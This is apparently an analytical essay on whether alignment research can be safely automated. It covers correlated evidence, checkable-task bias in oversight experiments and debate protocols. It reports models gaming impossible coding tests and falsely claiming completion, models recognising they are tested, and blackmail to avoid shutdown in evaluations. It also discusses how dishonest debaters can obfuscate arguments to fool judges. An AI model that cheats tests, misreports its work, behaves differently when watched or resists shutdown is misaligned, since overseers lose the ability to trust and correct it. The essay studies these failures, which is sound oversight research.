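Leike's team at Anthropic faced a mild version of this problem in 2025. In *Alignment is not solved*, he explains that the team's best overall measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the transcript. Scores improved a lot between the models released in May and those released in November. But some models show signs of recognising that they are being tested, so a better score could mean better behaviour or better recognition of tests. The team estimated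 the effect using measurements of the model's internal workings. For Claude Opus 4.5, it also found and removed a training dataset that had made the model much more aware of tests, and afterwards the model was less aware of tests and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that test awareness plays a fairly minor part, which is a sensible conclusion, but there is no known correct answer to check it against.

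Training can make such errors harder to spot. If developers reward an agent for research that reviewers approve of, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures as evidence that models already produce misleading work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. The developers could calculate these rates because they knew that the tasks were impossible. The figures show that models will misreport their work, but not how often reviewers miss misreporting when nobody knows whether a task can be done.

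Science has progressed despite much poor individual judgment because later experiments expose mistakes. This works better in physics than in psychology because hypotheses in physics are easier to test. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on later experiments to correct its final judgment, because the first sign of an overconfident assessment might be the release of a misaligned model.

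### Ten papers and one assumption

Their other main worry is that people will combine sound studies badly. They imagine an agent that has written ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all relying on the same unexamined assumption, such as a particular theory of how models acquire their characters.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each report one test, and the model passes all ten. Before seeing the results, a reviewer thinks the model is equally likely to be scheming or not. A model that is not scheming always passes. A scheming model passes each test half the time if the theory the papers share is right, and every time if the theory is wrong, because the tests then cannot detect scheming. Each paper correctly says that the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong.

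A reviewer who treats the papers as independent will calculate that a scheming model passes any one test with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55$, and all ten with probability

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025.$$

On this calculation, the probability that the model is scheming falls from 50 per cent to about 0.25 per cent. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the probability that a scheming model passes every test is really

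$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101.$$

The probability of scheming is then $0.101 / (1 + 0.101)$, or about 9 per cent, which is about 36 times the reviewer's figure. Ten more papers based on the same theory would lower the reviewer's mistaken figure to below one in 100,000, but the correct figure would stay at about 9 per cent.

The arithmetic is easy once someone has identified and quantified the assumption, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about assumptions that nobody has noticed. Papers can share such an assumption because copies of the same model wrote them all, the human reviewers have the same biases, or a whole field uses the same methods. The dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had set this possibility aside fails at the same time.

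Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but it would require trusting the agent to choose them. Engineers who write safety cases for other technologies have methods for mapping how pieces of evidence depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues think these might help.

### Two doubts about existing protocols

Many oversight protocols break a hard question into easier ones, let people judge those, and combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for a safety assessment, partly because some of the smaller questions will still need judgment. For example, people might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to whether the next agent is scheming. Protocols generally depend on one person being able to answer each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may well disagree on this one. Breaking up the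 question still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether that is true of alignment research.

The other doubt is about combining judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole. In theoretical accounts of debate, the debaters divide a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, so the claim holds if every step does. A judge can then test the whole argument by examining a single disputed step. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and a judge could find all ten papers sound and still arrive at 0.25 per cent.

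The published debate experiments provide little evidence against either doubt. A judge on QuALITY weighs several quotations, but all are genuine and come from one short story, and nobody has to estimate how likely they are to be misleading together. The doubts are theoretical, though, and Bowkis and colleagues have not shown experimentally that a protocol fails on correlated evidence.

### Safe and unsafe feedback

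Charlie Griffin's note for colleagues on the same institute's alignment team, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, compares alignment research with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more capable. It describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to get. For example, giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

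A developer training an AI to make money can move gradually toward feedback that is more direct but riskier. The developer could train it on the value of a virtual trading wallet, then a real wallet, and then the valuation of a whole company. Each step carries more financial and legal risk, but a failure at any of them would usually be survivable. Even work that is hard to grade gets feedback this way. A document about company culture may affect profits, and a good idea for making models more capable eventually raises benchmark scores.

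Griffin suspects that alignment research has no equivalent, because nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Safer signals, such as whether human evaluators think the research looks good, may not track what matters. He calls such tasks "unsafe to verify" and suggests that this may be part of what makes a task fuzzy. He adds that automating capabilities research may well be dangerous, but not because of the feedback.

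Alignment work on current models gets some feedback from outcomes. Leike reports that his team added training data to stop models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, and that the rate of such actions fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That rate comes from tests, but developers also hear from users when a released model misbehaves. Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models do. Griffin asks how much researchers can learn from these models, whose failures are survivable, about models whose failures would not be. He expects the answer to depend partly on whether capabilities grow gradually or in jumps.

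### How much do the fuzzy judgments matter?

Pfau put an early version of the correlation argument to Leike in response to his post. He argued that a model writing research code makes dozens of fuzzy decisions about what to plot and which patterns to mention, so nobody can separate out the fuzzy part and check it. Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much. In the post he also wrote that decisions based on research taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. Where models lack taste, researchers could let them try many ideas, keep the interesting findings and replicate those many times.

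Most of the decisions are probably unimportant, since one sensible way of plotting data is usually as good as another, but a reviewer has to know which ones are important. If four of a project's 200 judgment calls could reverse its conclusion, a reviewer who checks a random half of the calls has only about a 6 per cent chance of checking all four. The time a decision takes is also a poor guide to its importance, because a research group can choose a direction in an afternoon and spend a year following it. Replication catches results that arose by chance, but it does not test an assumption that every repetition shares.

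This disagreement can be tested. Researchers could take finished projects with complete records, replace one judgment call at a time with a reasonable alternative, rerun the analysis and count how often the conclusion changes. If it rarely changed, or if reviewers could identify beforehand which calls would change it, Leike's reply would look strong.

Leike also argued that developers can collect data from alignment researchers at work. A model meant only to match those researchers then doesn't have to generalise far beyond them, and the automated researcher would work out how to go further. Pfau replied that models might become too good in ways that people can't follow. A model that produces many papers' worth of work in a week would develop its own sense of what is worth pursuing, and training it to agree with people might make it unacceptably worse. Developers would have to either trust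 a judgment they don't understand or give up much of the gain in speed.

Bowkis and colleagues would add that researchers' own judgments are wrong on the tasks that matter here. But Leike's goal is a model as good as human researchers, who have the same flaws, so a stronger objection is that copies of a model are less independent than people. Different research groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, while thousands of copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Leike accepts that correlated errors are a worry, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, which would let them notice such errors and correct for them through instructions. This would work only for errors people can notice. Comparing many human teams with many runs of one model on the same solved problems would show how much more often the model's wrong answers coincide.

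The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), gives a more general reason for hope. He distinguishes research where the only question is whether a number went up, "normal science" such as biology or physics, and conceptual research, where people mostly have to rely on thinking about the problem. People have a weak record of reaching agreement in philosophy and in forecasting the distant future. But he thinks a lot of alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automated researchers could do much of it, including experiments on oversight itself, and so help with the conceptual part. Bowkis and colleagues could accept most of this and still object that every safety assessment, however good its experiments, ends with the conceptual task of deciding what those experiments jointly imply.

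### Will training on verifiable tasks be enough?

A more optimistic view is that developers will not need to supervise the fuzzy tasks. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to others, and that he is almost certain there is a reliable path to the unverifiable ones. He drew a comparison with early language models, which did not generalise well until training moved from GPT-1's narrow collection of fiction to GPT-2's broad sample of the internet. He expects training by trial and error to generalise in the same way as it spreads from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly sides with him but notes that models do less well outside what they trained on. It also points out that more work is verifiable than one might think,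 because many tasks have verifiable components.

Bowkis and colleagues reply that the fuzzy tasks models do well on, such as writing, are easy to supervise. People can judge writing reliably, and developers train models on those judgments, so good writing is weak evidence that skill has carried over from mathematics. Such training can't explain good performance on hard-to-supervise tasks, where human judgments are wrong.

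*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that can separate the two explanations for writing and conversation. They trained copies of a small, four-billion-parameter language model, varying only the training questions and the source of the reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, the untrained model won 4 per cent of comparisons. Training on mathematics with an automatic checker raised this to 30 per cent, so skill from verifiable tasks did carry over. But training on conversation, with rewards from a model of human preferences, raised it to 61 per cent. Another model, which other researchers had trained with a checker on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, also reached 30 per cent.

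This supports Bowkis and colleagues' explanation of why models write well, and is evidence against the idea that more verifiable questions are enough by themselves. It is limited evidence about frontier systems, because the models were small and another AI model judged the conversations. It also provides little evidence about tasks on which people are systematically wrong, because it concerns conversation, which people can supervise.

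Nobody can measure how well a skill has carried over to those tasks, because nobody can score them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest either understanding generalisation well enough to predict it or learning to evaluate the hard tasks. Most of their proposed experiments use substitutes with known answers, such as research that scientists completed after a model's training data ends. The most informative cases would be those in which the experts of the time were confidently wrong, as physicists were about the aether. If a model trained mainly on verifiable tasks sided with the later evidence more often than the experts had, that would support Amodei's view. If it repeated the experts' mistake, that would suggest it had learned their flawed judgment.

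## When does choosing checkable tasks bias the result, and in which direction?

Researchers cannot score a protocol on tasks that have no answer key, but a little algebra shows how much the missing scores matter. Let $p$ be the share of target tasks that are checkable, $C$ the protocol's mean benefit on those tasks, and $N$ its mean benefit on the rest. Its true mean benefit over all the target tasks is

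$$T = pC + (1-p)N.$$

An experiment that uses only checkable tasks estimates $C$, so its bias is

$$C - T = (1-p)(C - N).$$

The bias depends on how many target tasks nobody can check and on how differently the protocol does on them.

Take a protocol that adds 12 points to the overseer's accuracy on checkable tasks and takes away 3 points on the others, and let one target task in five be checkable. Then $p = 0.2$, $C = 12$, $N = -3$, and

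$$T = 0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times (-3) = 2.4 - 2.4 = 0.$$

The protocol has no benefit on average because its small loss on uncheckable tasks applies to four times as many tasks as its gain on checkable ones. An experiment on checkable tasks would still estimate a 12-point benefit, and adding more questions or cleaning up the answer key would only make that estimate more precise. In general, the true benefit is zero when $N = -pC/(1-p)$. If half the target tasks were checkable, the protocol would have to do 12 points of harm on the rest to cancel its benefit, but if only 5 per cent were, about 0.6 points of harm would be enough.

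Nobody knows $p$ for any real use of oversight, and its value depends on how tasks are weighted. A developer's overseers might review ten thousand routine code changes and make one decision about releasing a model. If most of the code changes are checkable, $p$ is close to 1 when every task counts equally. If the release decision carries most of the risk, tasks should be weighted by importance instead, and $p$ could be close to 0. The formula works with either weighting, provided that $C$ and $N$ use the same one.

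There is also a separate source of error, because many experiments don't use target tasks at all. No developer needs debate to find out what happens in a science-fiction story from the 1950s. If $E$ is the benefit on the tasks in the experiment, the total error is

$$E - T = (E - C) + (1-p)(C - N).$$

Researchers can shrink the term $E - C$ by testing on checkable tasks that developers want to supervise, but the other term remains however well they choose the tasks.

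### The better protocol can lose

Now compare the protocol above, A, with a protocol B that adds 8 points on checkable tasks and 2 points on the others.

| Protocol | Checkable tasks (20 per cent) | Other tasks (80 per cent) | All target tasks | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +12 | −3 | 0 | +12 |
| B | +8 | +2 | +3.2 | +4.8 |

A wins the experiment by 4 points, but B is better overall by 3.2. B comes out ahead overall whenever it beats A on the uncheckable tasks by more than $4p/(1-p)$ points, which is 1 point when $p = 0.2$.

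Comparing two protocols cancels the bias only if $C - N$ is the same for both, and here it is 15 for A and 6 for B. The bias also depends on what a protocol is compared with, so it could be large when researchers compare debate with consultancy and small when they compare debate with no help.

Trying many versions of a protocol can make the problem worse. Suppose each version's score on checkable tasks is the sum of two independent, normally distributed and equally variable parts, only one of which carries over to other tasks. If a team keeps the version with the highest score, then on average half of its lead over a typical version will come from the part that doesn't carry over. The winner is still probably better than the average version, but its advantage on the target tasks is about half what the experiment suggests.

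### When an experiment undersells a protocol

The experiment is unbiased if $C = N$, even if the two kinds of task look very different. If $C$ is lower than $N$, the experiment understates the protocol's benefit. For example, if the benefit is 4 points on checkable tasks and 9 on the rest, and 20% of tasks are checkable ($p = 0.2$), the true benefit is 8 points, twice what the experiment shows.

The studies in *Confirmation bias* suggest one way that choosing checkable tasks could bias the result. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues tested simple protocols on evaluators who knew that the model was usually but not always right, and found no overall advantage. But in one of the two studies, showing evaluators arguments for both answers improved their accuracy on the cases where the model was wrong. The overall result therefore depends on how often the model was wrong in the test.

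Suppose a protocol raises people's accuracy by 20 points when the model is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the model is right, perhaps by giving them reasons to doubt a good answer. In a test where the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the gains and losses cancel. On target tasks where the model is right only half the time, the same protocol would add 7.5 points. Models probably make more mistakes on hard open questions than on questions whose answers people already know, so tests like this would underestimate the protocol's benefit. But the 20-point gain might shrink on open questions, because wrong answers to them may be easier to defend.

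If Leike's guess about his team's labelled fuzzy tasks is right, those tasks also fit this pattern. $C$ would be close to zero because the tasks didn't need reasoning, and $N$ could be well above zero.

### What checkable tasks can establish on their own

Since accuracies lie between 0 and 100 per cent, $N$ could in principle be anything from −100 to +100 points. For protocol A, that puts the true benefit between

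$$2.4 - 80 = -77.6 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.4 + 80 = 82.4 \text{ points.}$$

This range would stay 160 points wide even with a million questions, because it comes from the tasks without an answer key, not from chance. Statisticians call this partial identification, meaning that the data limit a quantity to a range but can't determine its exact value. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reaches the same kind of result for predictive algorithms when the people who decided which cases got labels knew things the dataset doesn't record.

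Assumptions narrow the range. If the protocol never did harm on average, the true benefit would be at least 2.4 points. Kenton and colleagues' results on closed tasks are evidence against assuming this in general, because two of the four judges did worse with debate. If we instead assume that overseers without help are right half the time on the uncheckable tasks, the protocol could add or remove at most 50 points on those tasks, and the range would be −37.6 to 42.4.

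Researchers can do better by measuring how often a protocol changes the overseer's verdict, which doesn't require an answer key. A verdict that stays the same is exactly as accurate as before, whatever the right answer is. If verdicts change on only 15 per cent of the uncheckable tasks, then $N$ lies between −15 and +15, and the true benefit lies between −9.6 and 14.4 points. A person can't judge the same question twice with a fresh mind, so researchers would have to give the questions to two groups and compare their verdicts question by question. The method also gives only wide bounds for a protocol that changes many verdicts, which is the kind most likely to matter.

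Without such extra information, results on checkable tasks can still show that a protocol helps somewhere. A single failure on these tasks can also refute a universal claim, though no number of successes can establish one. For instance, the null results of Parrish and colleagues are evidence against the theory that two opposing arguments help any judge who knows less than the debaters.

### Reweighting

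A more ambitious approach is to estimate $N$ from those checkable tasks that resemble the uncheckable ones. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debate helped most when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Say that protocol A adds 15 points on checkable tasks that come with such a text and nothing on those that don't, and that 80 per cent of checkable tasks come with one. This gives the 12 points measured earlier. If only 10 per cent of the uncheckable tasks come with a text to quote, reweighting puts $N$ at $0.1 \times 15 + 0.9 \times 0 = 1.5$ points, and the true benefit at

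$$0.2 \times 12 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 3.6 \text{ points.}$$

This is a lot closer to the truth than 12, but reweighting gives the right answer only under two conditions.

Reweighting checkable tasks to match the target tasks can correct the bias only if there are checkable tasks of every relevant kind. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, illustrate the problem with an example from criminal justice. In New Hampshire, a person arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. A model that learns about reoffending from released defendants therefore has no examples of such people and can only extrapolate to them. Reweighting can't supply the missing cases, and it is unreliable when a kind of task is rare among the checkable ones. Suppose 60 per cent of target tasks but only 1 per cent of checkable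 ones require an overseer to weigh conflicting experiments. Each of those checkable tasks then has to count 60 times as much as it otherwise would, so in a study with 500 questions, five would carry 60 per cent of the weight in the estimate.

The second condition is that the recorded features capture whatever drives the benefit. In the running example, the true value of $N$ was −3, not 1.5. The protocol must therefore lose 5 points on uncheckable tasks without a text to quote, although it broke even on checkable tasks without one. Something other than the text caused this difference, and because it affects only tasks that nobody scored, the checkable data contain no sign of it.

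Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) to find acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they send for an invasive test. Some forms of the syndrome may not appear on an ECG, so doctors send those patients for the test for other reasons, such as their symptoms or a blood test. A normal-looking ECG can then be a sign of disease among tested patients, though not among untested ones, because a patient with a normal ECG probably wouldn't have been tested without some other warning sign.

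The team first built a simulation in which they knew the truth. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5. When 70 per cent of the cases were invisible on the ECG and doctors chose patients carefully, a model with perfect knowledge of the tested patients scored 0.38 on the untested ones. Reweighting by the information available to the model did not fix this. Reweighting by the true probabilities of being tested, including the information only the doctors had, raised the score above 0.5.

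In real hospital data, three models scored 0.740 to 0.770 among patients who had the invasive test and 0.381 to 0.478 among patients who had not. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the outcome was an operation to restore blood flow for tested patients and a major cardiac event within 30 days for untested patients. But models that the team trained on particular types of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 at predicting those cardiac events in the untested patients. The events were evidently predictable from an ECG, which makes selection a more likely explanation for the reversal.

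Oversight researchers usually don't know why someone was able to settle each answer, because datasets rarely record it. In a collection of scientific papers with known errors, for example, the errors are known because a reader found them. A protocol might do very well at finding these errors, but weighting the papers by subject, length and difficulty would not show how well it finds errors that every reader has missed.

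Reweighting fails more completely for tasks with no determinate answer, because gains in accuracy are undefined for them. It would still produce a number based on checkable tasks with similar features, but there would be no true value for that number to estimate.

It is sensible to leave tasks with no determinate answer out of the average and make a separate claim about them. If 20 per cent of target tasks are checkable, 50 per cent have an answer that nobody can check and 30 per cent have no determinate answer, the formula applies to the 70 per cent that have answers, with $p = 0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$.

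### Patients who never had a biopsy

Medical statisticians call a version of this problem verification bias. Researchers measure a scan's accuracy by comparing it with a definitive test such as a biopsy, but many patients whose scans look normal never have a biopsy. Counting only the patients who did biases the estimate of accuracy. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate the correction for verification bias with an invented cancer screening programme of 500 people. The scan looks abnormal for 100 of them. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 per cent, and correctly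 clears 35 of 60 people without cancer, a specificity of 58 per cent.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are like those who didn't. Two thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans have cancer. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans have it too. The scan therefore caught 67 of 117 cancers (57 per cent) and cleared 350 of 383 healthy people (91 per cent). This reverses the uncorrected result, in which the scan looked good at finding cancer and poor at clearing healthy people.

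The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on the few cancers found after a normal scan. With 2 such cancers instead of 5, it would be 77 per cent, and with none it would be 100 per cent. Cronin and Vickers also simulated a study of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test and the true AUC was 0.75. The corrected estimates were right on average, but 95 per cent of them fell between 0.577 and 0.860, so the study was about as precise as one that verified everyone but had 98 per cent fewer people.

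The correction also assumes that doctors decide whether to do a biopsy based only on the scan. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011), in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, point out that researchers can't test this with the data they have, because any other reasons weren't recorded. Sometimes the missing tests are also impossible or unethical. When a scan for the spread of cancer shows nothing, there is no spot to biopsy. Doctors now consider it unethical to give an invasive and risky test for blood clots in the lungs to patients who almost certainly don't have them.

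In most oversight experiments, the answer key exists before the overseer sees the question, so this exact bias doesn't arise. It would arise in everyday use, for example when overseers flag suspicious code written by an AI agent and engineers investigate mostly the flagged code. Here the overseers' verdict corresponds to the scan and the engineers' investigation to the biopsy. With the same numbers as in the cancer example, the overseers would seem to catch 91 per cent of the flawed code but would actually catch 57 per cent.

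Developers could correct for this by investigating a random sample of the approved code, which also ensures that only the verdict affects what they investigate. The sample has to be large enough to contain more than a handful of missed flaws. To measure a protocol's benefit, they would need such samples both with and without the protocol. This is feasible when checking just takes a lot of time or money, but not when checking is dangerous or when even a thorough investigation would not find the flaw.

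Using different kinds of answer key for different tasks can also bias the result. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple arm movement as a test for elbow fractures. The plan was to X-ray patients who failed the test and telephone the others a week or so later. The original analysis treated both checks as equivalent. But 181 patients who passed were X-rayed against the plan, and using their results to correct the analysis lowered the estimate of how reliably the test rules out fractures to below the 97 per cent that doctors wanted. An oversight benchmark that uses observed outcomes for some questions and a panel's vote for others has the same weakness, so it should report the two kinds of question separately.

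Verification bias is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, Greenes and Begg reviewed 145 diagnostic studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26 per cent had verification bias that the investigators hadn't recognised.

### Defendants whom no judge released

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described a closely related problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Researchers may want to know whether an algorithm would make better pretrial release decisions than judges, but they learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant. Judges also notice things that the records leave out, such as how a defendant behaves at the hearing, and *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) explains that ignoring such information makes evaluations misleading.

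Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to a lenient judge and 1,000 to a strict one. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 90 fail to return, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 72 fail to return. Researchers then have the algorithm pick the 100 riskiest of the lenient judge's 900 and treat them as if they had stayed in jail. If 40 of those 100 had failed to return, 50 failures remain among 800 releases, against 72 for the strict judge. Because the court assigned defendants at random, the two groups are comparable, and researchers don't have to guess what any jailed defendant would have done. The result reflects the combined decisions of the lenient judge and the algorithm, and provides no information about the 100 defendants whom even the lenient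 judge kept in jail.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the random assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects which cases get a label but doesn't depend on the unrecorded facts about those cases. A later version of the paper gives conditions under which the random assignment is enough to work out a classifier's error rate exactly, and bounds on the error rate for when those conditions fail.

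Oversight researchers could copy this for tasks that are hard to check by randomly assigning real research questions to a small or a large checking budget. The large budget might settle 40 per cent of its questions and the small budget 10 per cent. If a protocol's benefit fell from 12 points on the questions settled with the small budget to 6 on those settled with the large one, this would be evidence that the benefit shrinks as questions get harder to settle. Even the large budget would leave 60 per cent of its questions open, just as contraction leaves out the defendants nobody released.

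Loosening the standard for the answer key, for example by accepting a majority vote where Khan and colleagues required unanimity, wouldn't work. When a lenient judge releases someone, researchers can observe the outcome, but an experimenter who accepts a less certain vote has no outcome to check it against.

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed filling in missing labels by treating the experts' prediction as the truth in cases where experts almost always make the same decision. They tested this on reports to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where researchers learn whether a child later left the home only if a call worker passes the report on for investigation. On the real data, the filled-in labels made little difference to overall performance because there were few reports that workers were nearly certain to screen out. In a partly artificial dataset where the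 experts' confident decisions were correct by design, a model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on the unlabelled cases, but the team could see this only by scoring it with the filled-in labels.

Filling in answers in this way would give an oversight experiment an answer key for many more tasks, and it is reasonable wherever experts agree because they know the subject. De-Arteaga and colleagues left for later work the case in which experts agree because they share a misconception, as physicists once did about the aether. That case matters most for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, attributes the whole difficulty to data that come from the decision system people are trying to improve.

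## Which properties of checkable questions could flatter debate and AI assistance?

A property of the test questions inflates a protocol's measured benefit, making $C$ larger than $N$, if the property is more common among checkable questions than among target tasks and the protocol helps more where it is present. At least six properties could plausibly inflate the measured benefits of debate and AI assistance in this way. Researchers have tested some of them and only argued for others. A few features of the usual experiments instead make the protocols look less helpful.

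### One refutation can settle the question

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a game in which two agents take turns making short statements and a person then judges which gave the most true, useful information. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, which is most plausible when exposing one error ends the argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debate about a large code change. The reviewing AI claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, saying that the library behaves differently. The coding AI cites the documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs another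 version of the library. A person can quickly check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

A debater can refute the claim "this code is correct" with a single input that breaks it. A single flaw rarely refutes a safety assessment, because a problem in one of two hundred studies may weaken the assessment only a little. Debate also benefits when one of two answers must be right, since refuting the wrong one establishes the other. On an open question, refuting one proposal doesn't establish the other, because both may be bad.

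*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its own solution and there was no critic. Debate helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic typically supplied something concrete, such as an input on which the program fails. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable.

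Elasky and colleagues did not test fuzzy tasks and leave open whether the result carries over to them. The claim that debate gains less when a single refutation doesn't settle the question is therefore still supported only by argument, though the argument is good.

### Evidence that a debater can quote

This is the best-tested property. Debate did better when the debaters could quote a text that the judge could not see, and in experiments by Khan and colleagues, verified quotes helped judges more than arguments did. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of debate's gains come from finding evidence rather than from better checking of claims.

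Software can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it is representative. In a story of 5,000 words, a dishonest debater has few passages to choose from, and the opponent has read them all. But a safety assessment might draw on 200 studies, and if each had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, about ten would report a danger that does not exist. A debater could quote all ten accurately, and the judge would have to weigh them against the other 190.

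Checkable questions tend to come with compact evidence, even on controversial subjects, because somebody had to read the evidence to write the answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. The claims came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened them for several qualities, including whether reliable sources could verify them and whether the answer would stay the same over time, and a further selection by hand left 121. Although the public disagreed about the subject, published research had already settled these particular claims.

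### Questions with only one reading

A debater on the wrong side can exploit an ambiguous question by choosing the reading that favors its side, as happened in some of the TruthfulQA debates that judges got wrong. It can also use a vague word early and choose the meaning later. For example, a debater can say that a model "resists" shutdown and decide later whether that means the model complains or sabotages the attempt.

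Experimenters remove ambiguity from questions where they can. In one set of debates between people about physics problems, the debaters could ask a designated person what a question meant. This is sensible in an experiment, because arguments about wording would waste time, but on most target tasks no one can settle what the question means.

Disagreement is also less informative when a question is ambiguous. If informed people all give the same answer, at least one of two disagreeing debaters must be wrong, and the judge only has to find out which. But when honest experts disagree, a debate between two sincere debaters would produce much the same transcript as a debate between a sincere debater and a liar. The evidence that ambiguity reduces debate's benefit comes mainly from a handful of lost debates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

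### Arguments short enough to check

Debates about a short story rarely need more than a step or two to get from a passage to an answer. In a longer argument, a dishonest debater can hide one false step among many true ones, and the honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to say where. Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem.

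A dishonest debater can use elementary logic to build such an argument for a false claim $F$. The debater picks a statement $A$ that nobody can settle and that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts that $A$ is true and that if $A$ is true, $F$ is true. Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. It is the second if $A$ is true and the first if $A$ is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each assertion with two more of the same kind, using new unsettled statements, which makes four assertions with one false among them.

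After ten rounds there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ assertions, and still only one is false. An opponent who challenges one at random has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it, and would have to check 973 to have a 95 per cent chance. The judge hears one side say that every step holds and the other say that some step must fail, which is also what the judge would hear if a dishonest opponent attacked a long, correct argument.

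The problem arose in practice in the physics debates, where the team found that it could construct such arguments for every question it was studying. None of the debate experiments on reading tests or exam questions varied how many steps an argument needed, so there is no measurement of how the benefit changes with length. Still, it is fairly clear that short arguments favour the honest side.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol of this kind, in which an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. Writing everything out gives up a large advantage of debates that break a claim into parts, where the debaters only have to spell out the small part in dispute. It may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person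 can judge may have far too many steps for an AI to write down, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, which avoids the need to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover then chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

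In the example above, the estimator would give $A$ and the step from $A$ to $F$ a probability of 50 per cent each, which is too little to support $F$. To defend $F$, the prover would have to show that one of these figures is clearly too low, and it cannot, because nobody can settle $A$. The estimator wins without knowing where the flaw is. A prover with a sound argument could pick either part and show that it is almost certain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator does not need much more computing power than the prover for this strategy.

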